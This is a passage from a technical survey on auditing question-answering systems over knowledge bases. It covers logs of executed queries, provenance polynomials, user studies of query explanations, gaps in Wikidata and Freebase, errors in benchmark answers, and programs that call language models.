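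The audit also shows who has to fix the problem. Here it is the editor of the knowledge base, and retraining the neural network would not have helped.

### What the log has to contain

The auditor could do all this only because the log recorded which copy of the data the program used. Suppose an editor corrects New York's population the next day and the auditor then reruns the program on the live knowledge base. The program returns New York City, and the auditor can't tell whether the data has changed or the system gave the user something other than its program's result. A version number or a dated snapshot lets the auditor tell which happened.

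The log should also include the query that the software executed, which may differ from the one the model wrote if the software replaces unknown relations with similar ones. Anyone with the exact query and data can recompute the intermediate results, but it is still useful to store them because old copies of a large knowledge base take up space and people delete them. Stored results also show when a query timed out and returned only half a list. For a step like ArgMax, it helps to store the values it compared, since R2 contains the names of the cities but not their populations.

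Finally, the log has to record any fallback, such as Think-on-Graph's switch to the model's memory when its search fails. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that current traces of AI agents rarely show retries and fallbacks as separate phases. It also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, an auditor can't tell whether the system complied with the rule or violated it, however many events the log contains. "Every answer must come from the knowledge base" is such a rule, and checking it requires a field for the source of each answer.

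An empty field is also ambiguous, because a log with no fallback entry could mean either that no fallback happened or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of a phase. A question-answering system can more simply write "no fallback" beside every answer that came straight from a query.

### Which facts an answer rests on

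The saved sets show which entities passed through a program. They don't show which triples put them there. Database researchers call this information provenance. Take the question "Which directors have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar?" and a knowledge base with four relevant facts:

| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| *a* | (Best Actor Oscar, winner, Tom Hanks) |
| *b* | (Tom Hanks, worked with, Steven Spielberg) |
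| *c* | (Best Actor Oscar, winner, Daniel Day-Lewis) |
| *d* | (Daniel Day-Lewis, worked with, Steven Spielberg) |

A program with two hops returns Spielberg, and two paths support him. The simplest record, called lineage, lists everything that contributed: {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}. As Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain, this hides the fact that the answer doesn't need all four. Why-provenance keeps the paths apart:

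{{*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*}}

Each inner set is a witness, a group of facts enough to produce the answer by itself. An auditor who learns that *b* is false can see at once that the answer still holds.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned such records into something one can calculate with. They multiply facts that the query uses together and add the alternatives, so the provenance of Spielberg is the polynomial

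*ab* + *cd*.

The auditor can now replace each letter with a value and choose a meaning for plus and times:

| Question | Values | Plus and times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ways does the query reach Spielberg? | 1 for every fact | Ordinary addition and multiplication | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Does the answer survive if *b* is false? | False for *b*, true for the rest | "Or" and "and" | (true and false) or (true and true) = true |
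| How far can we trust the answer, if a path is as good as its weakest fact? | *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.7 | Maximum and minimum | max(0.5, 0.7) = 0.7 |

The values and the two operations must form a commutative semiring, which means that the usual rules of arithmetic hold, such as *x*(*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz*, except that subtraction need not exist. Green and colleagues proved that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same result as attaching them to the facts first and then running the query. The auditor can therefore compute the polynomial once and then try any number of assumptions without querying the knowledge base again.

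The polynomial also records how often the query used each fact. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, two answers both depend on facts *r* and *s*, so their lineages are identical, but their polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *r* is false, the first polynomial becomes zero and its answer can no longer be derived, but the second keeps the term 2*s*², so its answer can still be derived from *s* alone.

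Probabilities need more care. Suppose the question asks for American directors, which adds a fact *e* for Spielberg's nationality and makes the polynomial *abe* + *cde*. Let *a* to *d* each be true with probability 0.9 and *e* with probability 0.8, all independently. Each path then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Treating the two paths as independent gives 1 − (1 − 0.648)² ≈ 0.876 for the answer. This is too high, because both paths fail together if *e* is false. Taking *e* out first gives the right figure:

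0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.81)²) ≈ 0.771

The exact calculation can become extremely slow when many paths overlap. In *SPARQLcirc*, Wu, Hernández and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated work by storing one copy of each part that several paths or answers share. Their method collects the provenance through ordinary SPARQL queries, so it works on a public knowledge graph without changes to the server. They tested it with random probabilities on 1.78 billion Wikidata statements. For conventional databases, the PostgreSQL extension ProvSQL has functions that return the why-provenance or the polynomial of any query result, according to its documentation on PGXN.

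Provenance of this kind would probably have missed the error in the audit. The obvious witness for "Los Angeles" is that city's country and population, which are both correct. The wrong figure belongs to New York, which lost the comparison. Deleting that figure would leave the answer unchanged, but correcting it would change the answer to New York City. Programs that compare, count or exclude things depend on facts that don't appear on any path to the answer. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) notes that plain polynomials don't capture aggregation, and Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, points out that there is no generally accepted version for difference or recursion. For such steps, a list of every value the program compared is a safer record, though a cruder one.

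### Checking thousands of answers at once

Programs written in a fixed vocabulary are easy to search. Suppose an employer uses a question-answering system on its staff records but does not allow the system to use dates of birth. An auditor can search the log for the date-of-birth relation and find every executed query that contains it. Someone searching chains of thought would have to anticipate "in her late fifties", "close to retirement" and many other phrases. The search would also miss cases where the model used age without mentioning it.

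But the search finds only what the programs name. A query that sorts people by year of graduation uses age indirectly, so the auditor has to search for likely substitutes too. And if a language model reads the results and writes the answer itself, it may use dates of birth that an earlier query returned for a permitted purpose.

An auditor can use the same kind of search to test a suspicion about the network. After finding one question about a place of death answered with a place of birth, the auditor can retrieve every logged question that contains "die" or "death" and whose program uses the place-of-birth relation. This gives a short list of probable errors, including those where the wrong relation happened to give the right answer.

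When someone corrects a fact, the auditor will want to know which past answers depended on it. If the system stored the provenance of each answer, an index from facts to answers gives the list immediately. *How and Why is An Answer (Still) Correct?* (2020) describes a system that uses such indices to keep answers and their polynomials up to date while a knowledge graph changes. But it leaves queries with aggregates and ordering to future work, and the index could fail for these queries. For example, an index of witnesses would not list the "Los Angeles" answer after the correction to New York's population.

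Rerunning every logged program on the corrected data is slower but catches that case, and the training of the early Freebase parsers showed that it is feasible on a fairly large scale. The auditor should check the answers that change. Some will have changed for other reasons, such as an election, so the auditor should also rerun the programs on the old copy of the data with only the one fact corrected.

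Rules can also apply before an answer goes out. Summers describes software that rewrites each query so that the database checks a rule while running the query. In one example, an agent prepares a tax return, and the rules require every expense to come from a real receipt and allow at most half the cost of a meal to count as a business expense. The checks added almost no running time on five database systems. Language models that judged 13 queries against up to 32 simple rules were far slower and became less reliable as the number of rules grew. The rewriting method doesn't yet cover queries with negation or recursion.

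### Who can read a program

All of this assumes that the auditor understands the program. Most people can't read SPARQL, so researchers have tried to make queries readable for them and tested whether their methods work.

The best evidence about non-experts comes from *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018). In the study, 35 crowd workers answered questions about Wikipedia tables, each with seven candidate queries. They saw a paraphrase of every query, such as "maximum value in column Year where Country is Greece", and a table with highlighted cells. They had to pick the correct query or say that there was none. Over 405 different questions, they were right 78.4% of the time. Workers who saw only the formal queries could not identify the correct ones.

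Each worker judged 20 questions, 700 in all, and the seven candidate queries included a correct one in 392 cases. The workers picked a correct query in 312 of these, or 80%. The overall figure of 78.4% implies that they rejected all the candidates in about 237 of the other 308 cases and accepted a wrong query in the remaining 71 or so, or 23%. Someone checking a single program may do better or worse, because comparing seven alternatives could help or distract.

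Some of the wrong queries in the study were spurious, meaning they reached the right answer by the wrong method, so the workers could reject them only by studying the explanation. One question was about the last year a team played in the USL A-League, an American soccer league. A spurious query instead found the earliest year in which the team had its highest value in the column for a cup competition, which was also 2004, the right answer.

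The highlights mark the cells that produced the answer, the other cells that the query examined, and the columns it used. If a query for the most populous city returned Los Angeles, New York's population would also be highlighted, so an auditor could spot an error in it. In a separate test with 20 workers, adding highlights to the paraphrases cut the average time for 20 questions from 24.7 to 16.2 minutes, without changing accuracy. But highlights alone can't always distinguish one query from another. "More than 4" and "at least 5 and less than 17" highlight the same cells if no value in the table is 17 or higher.

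Letting people correct individual steps seems to help as well. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports a study with 24 participants, ten of whom had never used SQL. Its tool, STEPS, described each part of a query in a sentence that participants could edit. They got 86% of the tasks they completed right with STEPS, compared with 57% and 68% with two rival tools. People with and without SQL experience performed about equally well. All the participants came from mailing lists at one university, so they may have been more comfortable with formal instructions than the general public.

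An auditor who knows SQL can still fail to catch a wrong query. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 tasks each to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used a tool in which GPT-4o wrote the SQL, which they could inspect and edit. The other ten wrote their queries by hand. The people using the tool were faster but got 46% of the tasks right, compared with 64% for those writing by hand. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most of the wrong queries ran normally and produced a believable table, and a participant's approving remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer.

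Ipeirotis and Zheng also review earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, step-by-step explanations, diagrams and dialogues brought no significant gain over editing the generated query directly, although non-experts found the step-by-step version more useful. In another, 30 participants tested SQLucid, a tool that combines explanations, highlights and direct editing. Accuracy was 85% with SQLucid, compared with 56% and 67% with two older tools. The display's design and the difficulty of the errors probably both affect the results.

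These studies concern tables and SQL. For knowledge bases, *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (Mo, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) broke Freebase queries into simple questions with intermediate answers, which suits multi-hop programs well. Crowd workers reworded the steps to produce training data, but nobody measured how well they could spot a wrong step. In *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020), 22 non-experts gave provenance-based explanations scores from 3 to 5, but these ratings don't measure whether the explanations help people find mistakes.

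A paraphrase can also be wrong. Berant and colleagues generated their paraphrases from the same grammar rules as the queries, so each one matches its query closely, though the wording is clumsy. Mo and colleagues estimate that 3.1% of their reworded steps were still inaccurate after cleaning. If a language model writes the paraphrase, it may describe what the user asked for instead of what the program does, and the reader will approve a faulty query. For an audit, the paraphrases should come from fixed rules, or someone who can read the programs should check a sample of them.

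### What a wider audit demands

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for auditing AI agents, which also send emails, make payments and pass tasks to one another. An executed program satisfies some of them much better than others:

| Condition | The auditor's question | What it requires in a question-answering system |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The executed queries and their results |
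| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed queries, retries and fallbacks |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every field that a rule refers to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The versions of the linker and the model, and the edit history of the data |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

An auditor can answer the first question almost completely from the program and its results. The trace doesn't show who entered the wrong population figure, so the auditor can't tell from it who is responsible.

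A program also doesn't stop someone from changing the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none, logs that only accept additions, hash chains, and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the links, so a signature or a copy held by an outsider gives better protection. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is not a serious obstacle.

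Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must record, among other things, which reference database they checked. The article doesn't list particular fields for other high-risk systems, so a log without the executed query or the version of the data might comply, depending on how regulators interpret the duty and what standards specify.

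Whether the duty applies to a question-answering system depends on its use. A system that helps decide whom to hire may well count as high-risk, but one that answers trivia doesn't. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

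### Proofs that depend on an ontology

Some designers want to prove in advance that a system can't break its rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture called Agentic Redux for areas such as healthcare billing. A human expert first writes an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the area, how they relate and which rules apply. A language model then helps turn it into code. Agents can only propose changes, and a central component with access to the system's whole state accepts a proposal only if it would break no rules.

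Sterling gives the example of two agents sharing a budget of $100,000, where one proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either proposal fits the budget, but together they exceed it, so agents acting independently could overspend. The central component prevents this by accepting the first proposal and rejecting the second, and it records both decisions in an append-only log.

One theorem guarantees that the stated rules always hold, even if a language model hallucinates or an attacker manipulates it. Another guarantees a log entry for every decision. Both give an auditor more assurance than rerunning a program does, because they cover every future run as well as the logged ones. But they apply to the mathematical model of the system, and Sterling recommends separate monitoring because real software has bugs.

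The theorems take the rules as given. Suppose an expert describing a population register writes that every person has exactly one citizenship. The system will then reject a dual citizen's second passport every time, and correctly log that accepting it would have broken a rule. The proof remains valid because it shows only that the system follows the rule as written, not that people can have only one citizenship. Sterling explicitly excludes badly specified rules from the guarantee, along with the accurate recording of information from outside the system. An auditor would have to find the mistake by comparing the ontology with citizenship law, or by noticing that the rejected applications all come from people with two passports.

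## Missing facts, relations and operations

A correct program can still fail if the knowledge base lacks a fact it needs, such as one of Marie Curie's citizenships. It can also fail if the knowledge base's vocabulary has no relation for the link that the question depends on, or if the program language has no operation for the calculation.

### How much is missing

Most people in the large public knowledge bases have no recorded place of birth. West, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering*, put the share above 70% for Freebase, where 99% of people also had no recorded ethnicity. Wikidata has similar gaps. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded data on 6.5 million people in August 2026:

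| Property | Share of people with a statement |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 80.3% |
| Citizenship | 38.3% |
| Place of birth | 36.1% |
| Ethnic group | 1.2% |

A program is more likely to miss people when a question needs several facts about each of them. To find the Peruvian citizens who were born in Lima, it needs both citizenship and place of birth. If the two were missing independently, 0.383 × 0.361 ≈ 14% of people would have both facts recorded. The real figure is probably higher, since an editor who adds one often adds the other.

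Coverage also varies a lot between groups and relations. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports that dates of birth, parties and offices are almost complete for 4,325 speakers, but only about 24% have a place of education recorded. A program could sort these politicians by age quite reliably, but a search for those who studied in Heidelberg would miss most of them.

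The gaps are also uneven across regions. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the citizenship statements that Kronk counted. A program that counts people by citizenship would rank Norway sixth, not far behind Indonesia, which has about fifty times as many inhabitants. Every statement it counts may be true, but the ranking partly reflects how well Wikidata's editors and sources cover each country.

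### "No" or "not recorded"

If a program looks for a fact and finds nothing, there are two ways to read the result. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not in the knowledge base is false. Under the open-world assumption, it may be true or false. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, point out that the closed-world reading suits a company database that lists every employee, while most web-scale knowledge bases need the open-world one. They illustrate the difference with a small knowledge base in which Curie's only citizenship is Polish:

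| Was Marie Curie a citizen of … | Closed world | Open world | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia? | No | Unknown | No |
| France? | No | Unknown | Yes |

A program can never answer "no" under the open-world reading, and sometimes does so wrongly under the closed-world reading. A common compromise is to assume that if the knowledge base has at least one value for a person and a relation, it has all of them. This works well for places of birth, but here it would lead us to conclude that Curie was not French.

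The same small knowledge base lists Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry. For the question "How many Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win?", a correct program would collect her awards, keep the Nobel Prizes, count them and return 1. An auditor who reran the program and checked every triple in the trace would find no mistake, because the trace can't include the missing triple for the Chemistry prize.

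Missing facts affect some operations more than others. If every stored fact is true, every entity that a Hop or Filter returns is correct, though the list may be incomplete. ArgMax, counting and negation have no such guarantee, because a single missing fact can make the result wrong. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, a query for the astronomer who discovered the most planets may return the wrong person if Geoffrey Marcy is missing. A system could reasonably present a list from a few hops as "at least these", but it has no equivalent wording for a superlative.

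One remedy is to record where the data is complete. If an editor states that the list of Curie's doctoral students is complete, a program can safely answer that she did not supervise Louis de Broglie, who is not on it. Knowing the total number of facts also helps. If Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base has two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%.

Where nobody knows the total, statistics can sometimes estimate it. One method treats recent edits to Wikidata as a random sample of the real world. If a class has *D* members in the knowledge base, and *f₁* of the *n* members in the sample appear only once, the estimated true size is

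*D* / (1 − *f₁*/*n*).

If 900 members are on record and 10 of 100 sampled members were seen only once, the estimate is 1,000, so about a hundred are missing. Razniewski and colleagues report that such estimators converged on the true number for five of the eight Wikidata classes tested. An auditor could use the estimate to decide how far to trust a count, but it wouldn't show which members are missing.

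### When the vocabulary lacks the relation

Yih and colleagues could not write a full query for 1,073 of the 5,810 questions in WebQuestions, or 18.5%. Gaps in Freebase explain at most that share, because the 1,073 also include badly posed questions and some that needed a description as an answer. WebQSP leaves out all 1,073, so it doesn't train systems to decline to answer. When F1 is the reward, training also favors guessing over returning an empty answer, which scores zero.

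*Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) introduced GrailQAbility, a benchmark of 50,507 questions from GrailQA. The researchers deleted entity types, relations, entities and individual facts from Freebase until a third of the questions had no answer. They favoured obscure items because these are more likely to be missing in practice. A system should respond that no program can express the question if a relation it needs is gone, but should still write the correct program, which returns nothing, if only a fact is gone.

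The table shows results for TIARA, the best overall of three systems. For an unanswerable question, F1 measures only whether the system gave no answer. The last column also requires the system to produce the right program or correctly judge that none exists.

| Version of TIARA | Answerable: F1 | Unanswerable: F1 | Unanswerable: program also right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answerable questions | 82.8 | 59.0 | 9.0 |
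| The same, but declines when its scores are low | 76.8 | 70.8 | 41.8 |
| Trained on both kinds | 81.0 | 86.8 | 52.3 |
| The same, but declines when its scores are low | 76.0 | 91.3 | 69.8 |

The ordinary version answered about 40% of the questions it should have declined. The most cautious version answered only 9% of them, but it scored almost seven points lower on the questions that had answers.

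Systems also declined for the wrong reason. When only a fact was missing, the most cautious version of another system, ReTraCk, had an F1 of 76.4 but produced the right program only 10.8% of the time. It usually reported that no program was possible, although Freebase still had the relation. Someone trying to fix the problem would then look for a gap in the vocabulary when only one triple was missing.

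When the systems did answer, they often used a related but wrong relation. One question was which leagues belong to the same football league system as the Highland Football League. The original answer had seven. With the relation for league systems deleted, one system looked up leagues that play the same sport and returned 152. For a question about which power plugs can handle more than 50 hertz, ReTraCk used the rated voltage instead of the frequency. A reader can catch both mistakes by comparing the program with the question, but mistakes caused by a missing fact are much harder to catch this way.

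A later system, *RetinaQA* (2024), was designed for both answerable and unanswerable questions. Language models that read retrieved facts have the same difficulty. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) had a model choose its answers from a retrieved part of the graph and allowed it to reply "unknown". On the Complex WebQuestions test set, 22% of its responses were correct entities, 55% wrong entities and 23% "unknown". The researchers then trained a small graph network to flag wrong answers. Letting the model revise the flagged answers raised F1 by 13 to 14.5 points across their benchmarks. Some systems, like that of Liu and colleagues, fall back on the model's memory instead of declining to answer.

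A refusal is more useful if it includes the reason. In *PassiveQA* (2026), fixed conditions determine the reason before a language model words the refusal, so that users can tell whether a topic is absent or is present but lacks the information they need. A system with an executor could be more specific, because ordinary software can check whether a relation exists and whether it has a value for the entity in question.

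### Questions that the program language cannot express

The Neural Symbolic Machine has only four functions and no loops, and KBQA-R1 and GAPD have six actions. Many ordinary questions need something else:

| Question | What it needs | What the existing operations do |
|---|---|---|
| Which US cities have never hosted the Summer Olympics? | Subtracting one set from another | Neither language can remove items that belong to another set |
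| Which US cities have fewer people now than in 1950? | Comparing two dated figures for each city | ArgMax ranks cities against each other, and Compare tests values against one fixed number |
| Which country has the most cities of over a million people? | A separate count for each country | Count gives one total for one set |

SPARQL can express all three. With simplified relation names, and assuming that everything with a population is a city, the last one is:

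```
SELECT ?country (COUNT(DISTINCT ?city) AS ?n) WHERE {
  ?city country ?country .
  ?city population ?p .
  FILTER (?p > 1000000)
}
GROUP BY ?country
ORDER BY DESC(?n)
LIMIT 1
```

This is still fairly readable, but it can go wrong in new ways. If two countries tie, the last line silently drops one of them. These operations are also sensitive to missing facts. If the knowledge base doesn't record that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics, a program for the first question will list it among the cities that never hosted the Games.

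Each function added to the interpreter makes correct programs harder to find in training. Suppose that a program starts from one entity and that every expression applies one of *F* functions to a saved set and one of 100 relations, roughly the number that code assistance leaves. The first expression then has 100*F* options. The second has 200*F*, because there are now two saved sets to choose from. A program with *L* expressions has

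(100*F*)ᴸ × *L*!

possible forms:

| Functions | Two expressions | Three expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 6 million |
| 4 | 320,000 | 384 million |
| 8 | 1.28 million | 3.07 billion |

These figures are too high for real systems, since ArgMax, for example, accepts only relations that lead to numbers or dates. But they show why Liang and colleagues began training with Hop alone and short programs. The number of options a function adds also depends on its inputs. Subtraction takes two saved sets and no relation, so it adds only a few options at each step. A loop enlarges the search much more, because it removes the limit on how many steps a program can run. More functions also create more spurious programs.

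Language models that write SPARQL have seen many queries in training, so they don't have to discover grouping by trial and error. But both the models and the people who write the benchmarks can still get grouping wrong.

### Errors in the official answers

DBLP-QuAD is a benchmark of questions about computer science publications. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) describes a repair of the benchmark's reference queries. Some had used the wrong relation, left out the grouping step, aggregated incorrectly or returned an arbitrary part of a longer list. The researchers also clarified 547 questions that left out something the reference query required. Their system scored 57.6% on the old version and 79.0% on the repaired one, although part of the gain may come from the clearer questions.

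The most widely used benchmarks have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues judged 52% of their WebQSP sample correct, along with 49% of a sample of 300 from Complex WebQuestions and 30% of a sample of 60 from GrailQA. The rest included bad questions as well as wrong, outdated and incomplete answers. For example, "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer. *KG-RAG* (2024) describes a question from Complex WebQuestions about who led France from 1079 until 2012. Its system found Nicolas Sarkozy but replied that it didn't know, because nobody led France for that long. The reply was sensible, but a benchmark that lists "Sarkozy" as the answer would mark it wrong.

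These errors make high scores hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues report an F1 of 86.1 on WebQSP for GAPD. If only 52% of the items are sound, they can contribute at most 52 points, so at least 34 points must come from items that the auditors rejected. On GrailQA, where GAPD scored 89.5, the same calculation gives at least 59 points. Because the samples are small, either figure could be off by ten points or more, but it is fairly safe to conclude that systems get a lot of credit on faulty items.

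A high score means that a system's results agree with the official answers, whether or not those answers are true. GAPD's 2.7-point lead over KBQA-R1 on WebQSP might come from sound questions, or from matching the official answers to faulty questions more often.

To build their own benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write questions, each with an answer and a Wikidata query. They kept a question only if its query returned the same answer, allowing up to three attempts to repair the query. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 passed, and the researchers judged 96% of a sample of 300 correct. The method can't catch errors in Wikidata, because the answer and the check both rely on it. It also keeps only questions that Wikidata can answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system declines to answer when it should.

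### Filling the gaps

Link prediction estimates missing triples from patterns in the existing ones. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) uses a method called ComplEx, which represents every entity and relation as a list of complex numbers. The score of a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) is the real part of

Σₖ *hₖ* · *rₖ* · *t̄ₖ*,

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Training adjusts the numbers so that known triples score higher than invented ones. The bar lets the score depend on direction. With just one number each, *h* = 1, *r* = i and *t* = i, the triple scores 1 · i · (−i) = 1, while the reversed triple scores i · i · 1 = −1. The method can therefore learn that Lincoln was born in Hodgenville without also concluding that Hodgenville was born in Lincoln.

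A high score from a link predictor means only that a triple fits the pattern. Most people are citizens of the country they were born in, so the predictor may well assign that citizenship to someone who later gave it up. If the predicted triple goes into the knowledge base, even a correct program will return the wrong country, and a reader won't find the mistake by checking the program.

Another option is to let a language model supply the missing fact. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* by deleting important triples, so that they knew what was missing. When they deleted 40% of these from the graph for Complex WebQuestions, Generate-on-Graph added 507 facts from the model's memory, and only 2.6% matched a deleted triple. The researchers' own system, which adds a fact only if it finds support in Wikipedia, added 158, of which 15.2% matched. A fact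 that doesn't match may still be true, so the share that didn't match isn't an error rate.

Of the added facts that were correct, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage in any of the 6,040 articles searched, so a missing passage is weak evidence that a fact is false. Kang and colleagues explain that many facts in Freebase's format never appear in a single passage, and they did not try to combine several passages. The stricter policy was nearly as accurate as Generate-on-Graph, with 38% of answers correct against 39%. But about 30% of each system's correct answers came directly from the language model, not through the graph.

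Extracting facts from websites at least gives each fact a source. According to *Wikidata as a seed for Web Extraction* (2024), 65,074 of the 223,281 Wikidata entries linked to the music site MusicBrainz had no statement of sex or gender. About 94% of the site's pages give this property, but the paper's extractor got it right only 19.4% of the time. If it ran on every incomplete entry, it would supply about 11,900 correct values, which editors would have to separate from the mistakes.

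A language model can also build a knowledge base from text, so that it isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. *KG-RAG* did this with web snippets for about a hundred questions and produced 9,604 nodes and 3,175 relation names, or about one name for every three nodes. Many of these names probably mean nearly the same thing. If one film is stored under "starred in" and another under "acted in", a hop along either relation misses a film, and the resulting list doesn't show that anything is missing. Merging the names would fix this, but a person or program would have to decide which ones mean the same thing.

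With any of these methods, the knowledge base should label each added triple with its source and the method that produced it. An auditor could then use an answer's provenance to check whether the answer still holds without the added triples. Without labels, the auditor can't distinguish a predicted birthplace from one that an editor copied from a birth register.

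## Extending programs to open-ended tasks

"Which countries border Russia?" suits a program well. One hop from Russia along a border relation returns a set of countries, and anyone can compare that set with the correct one. Two other requests are harder, and adding facts to the knowledge base would not help much with either:

| Task | Does a fixed vocabulary cover it? | Is there one correct result? | How can someone tell whether the system succeeded? |
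|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries border Russia? | Yes, one relation is enough | Yes, a set of countries | By comparing two sets |
| Which of these complaints is the most serious? | No, the complaints are free text | People may disagree about which one it is | By weighing injuries against costs |
| Write a fair summary of the dispute | No | No, many different summaries could be fair | By judgement, and the two sides may judge differently |

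A task is open-ended if no fixed vocabulary covers it, if it has no single correct answer, or if success depends on someone's judgement. Researchers have extended programs to such tasks mainly by letting a program call a neural model as one of its functions, or by letting an agent write general code or call a set of tools.

### Programs that call a model

Binder writes programs in SQL or Python that call a language model for any step the programming language can't handle. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table of shirts and a question asking for the top-selling shirt that comes from North America and contains no chemicals. The table lists countries but not continents, so the program calls the model to produce a yes/no column showing whether each country is in North America, and ordinary SQL does the filtering and sorting.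 A call can also return a single value. To find the shirt most suitable for a formal event, Binder sends the model the shirt column with the words "The most formal?", and the model picks one.

A program can leave any share of the work to the model, from none to all of it. Cheng and colleagues point out that a call to the model may contain the whole question and the whole table, which is the same as asking the model directly. An answer returned by a program may therefore have been generated entirely by the model.

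They tested Binder on WikiTableQuestions, using Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, both to write the programs and to answer the calls. Earlier annotators had been unable to write SQL for about a fifth of the questions. The table gives accuracy on the development questions:

| Method | No SQL from annotators | SQL from annotators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex answers directly | 40.3 | 53.4 | 50.5 |
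| Codex writes plain SQL | 31.2 | 68.4 | 60.2 |
| Binder | 41.3 | 71.8 | 65.0 |

Binder did hardly better than Codex answering directly on the questions that SQL couldn't express. Almost all of its advantage comes from the other questions, where conventional software can do most of the computation.

Plain SQL correctly answered 31.2% of the questions that supposedly can't be expressed in SQL, partly by accident. In a sample of 100 such questions that both methods answered correctly, 33% of the plain SQL programs were spurious, compared with 12% of Binder's. A model is less likely to write a program that is only accidentally right when the language can express what the question means.

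Other researchers have built model calls into query languages. *SUQL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds two functions to SQL for querying data that mixes tables with text. ANSWER answers a question about a piece of text, and SUMMARY summarises the text. *Semantic Operators* (2024) defines versions of filtering, joining, ranking, grouping and aggregation that take their conditions in ordinary language.

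Table-augmented generation adds a last stage in which the model reads the query's result and writes the answer. *Text2SQL is Not Enough* (Biswal, Patel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to summarise the reviews of the highest-grossing romance film considered a "classic". The model judges from the titles which films are classics, SQL selects the romances and ranks them by revenue, and the model summarises the reviews of the top film, *Titanic*.

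Biswal and colleagues also wrote 80 questions that need either outside knowledge or an interpretation of text. Pipelines of this kind answered 55% correctly, while standard methods never exceeded 20%. But people who knew the tables wrote these pipelines by hand, so the result doesn't show that a model could have written them. The accuracy figures also leave out the most open-ended quarter of the benchmark, which consists of requests such as "Provide information about the races held on Sepang International Circuit". The researchers only discuss example answers to these requests.

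### Which steps an auditor can rerun

Suppose a shop stores these complaints, and a manager asks "Which kettle complaint from November is the most serious?"

| Number | Product | Received | Cost | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle | 3 November | $40 | The lid popped open and the steam scalded my hand. |
| 2 | Kettle | 9 November | $900 | It leaked overnight and ruined the kitchen floor. |
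| 3 | Kettle | 17 November | $55 | My son nearly burned himself on the handle. |
| 4 | Kettle | 21 November | $25 | The switch broke after a week. |
| 5 | Toaster | 24 November | $60 | It caught fire and I burned my arm. |

A program in SUQL's notation might be:

```
SELECT number FROM complaints
WHERE product = 'kettle'
  AND received BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'
  AND ANSWER(text, 'was anyone hurt?') = 'Yes'
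ORDER BY cost DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

| Step | Complaints left | What supports the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep kettles | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rerunning the step |
| Keep November | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rerunning the step |
| Keep complaints in which someone was hurt | 1 | The model's opinion of four texts |
| Sort by cost and take the first | 1 | Rerunning the step with the model's four answers |

The program also interprets "most serious" by ranking complaints by injury first and then by highest cost. No executor can confirm that the manager meant this, but the manager can read the program and disagree. A Binder-style call with the words "The most serious?" would return a complaint without showing any criterion.

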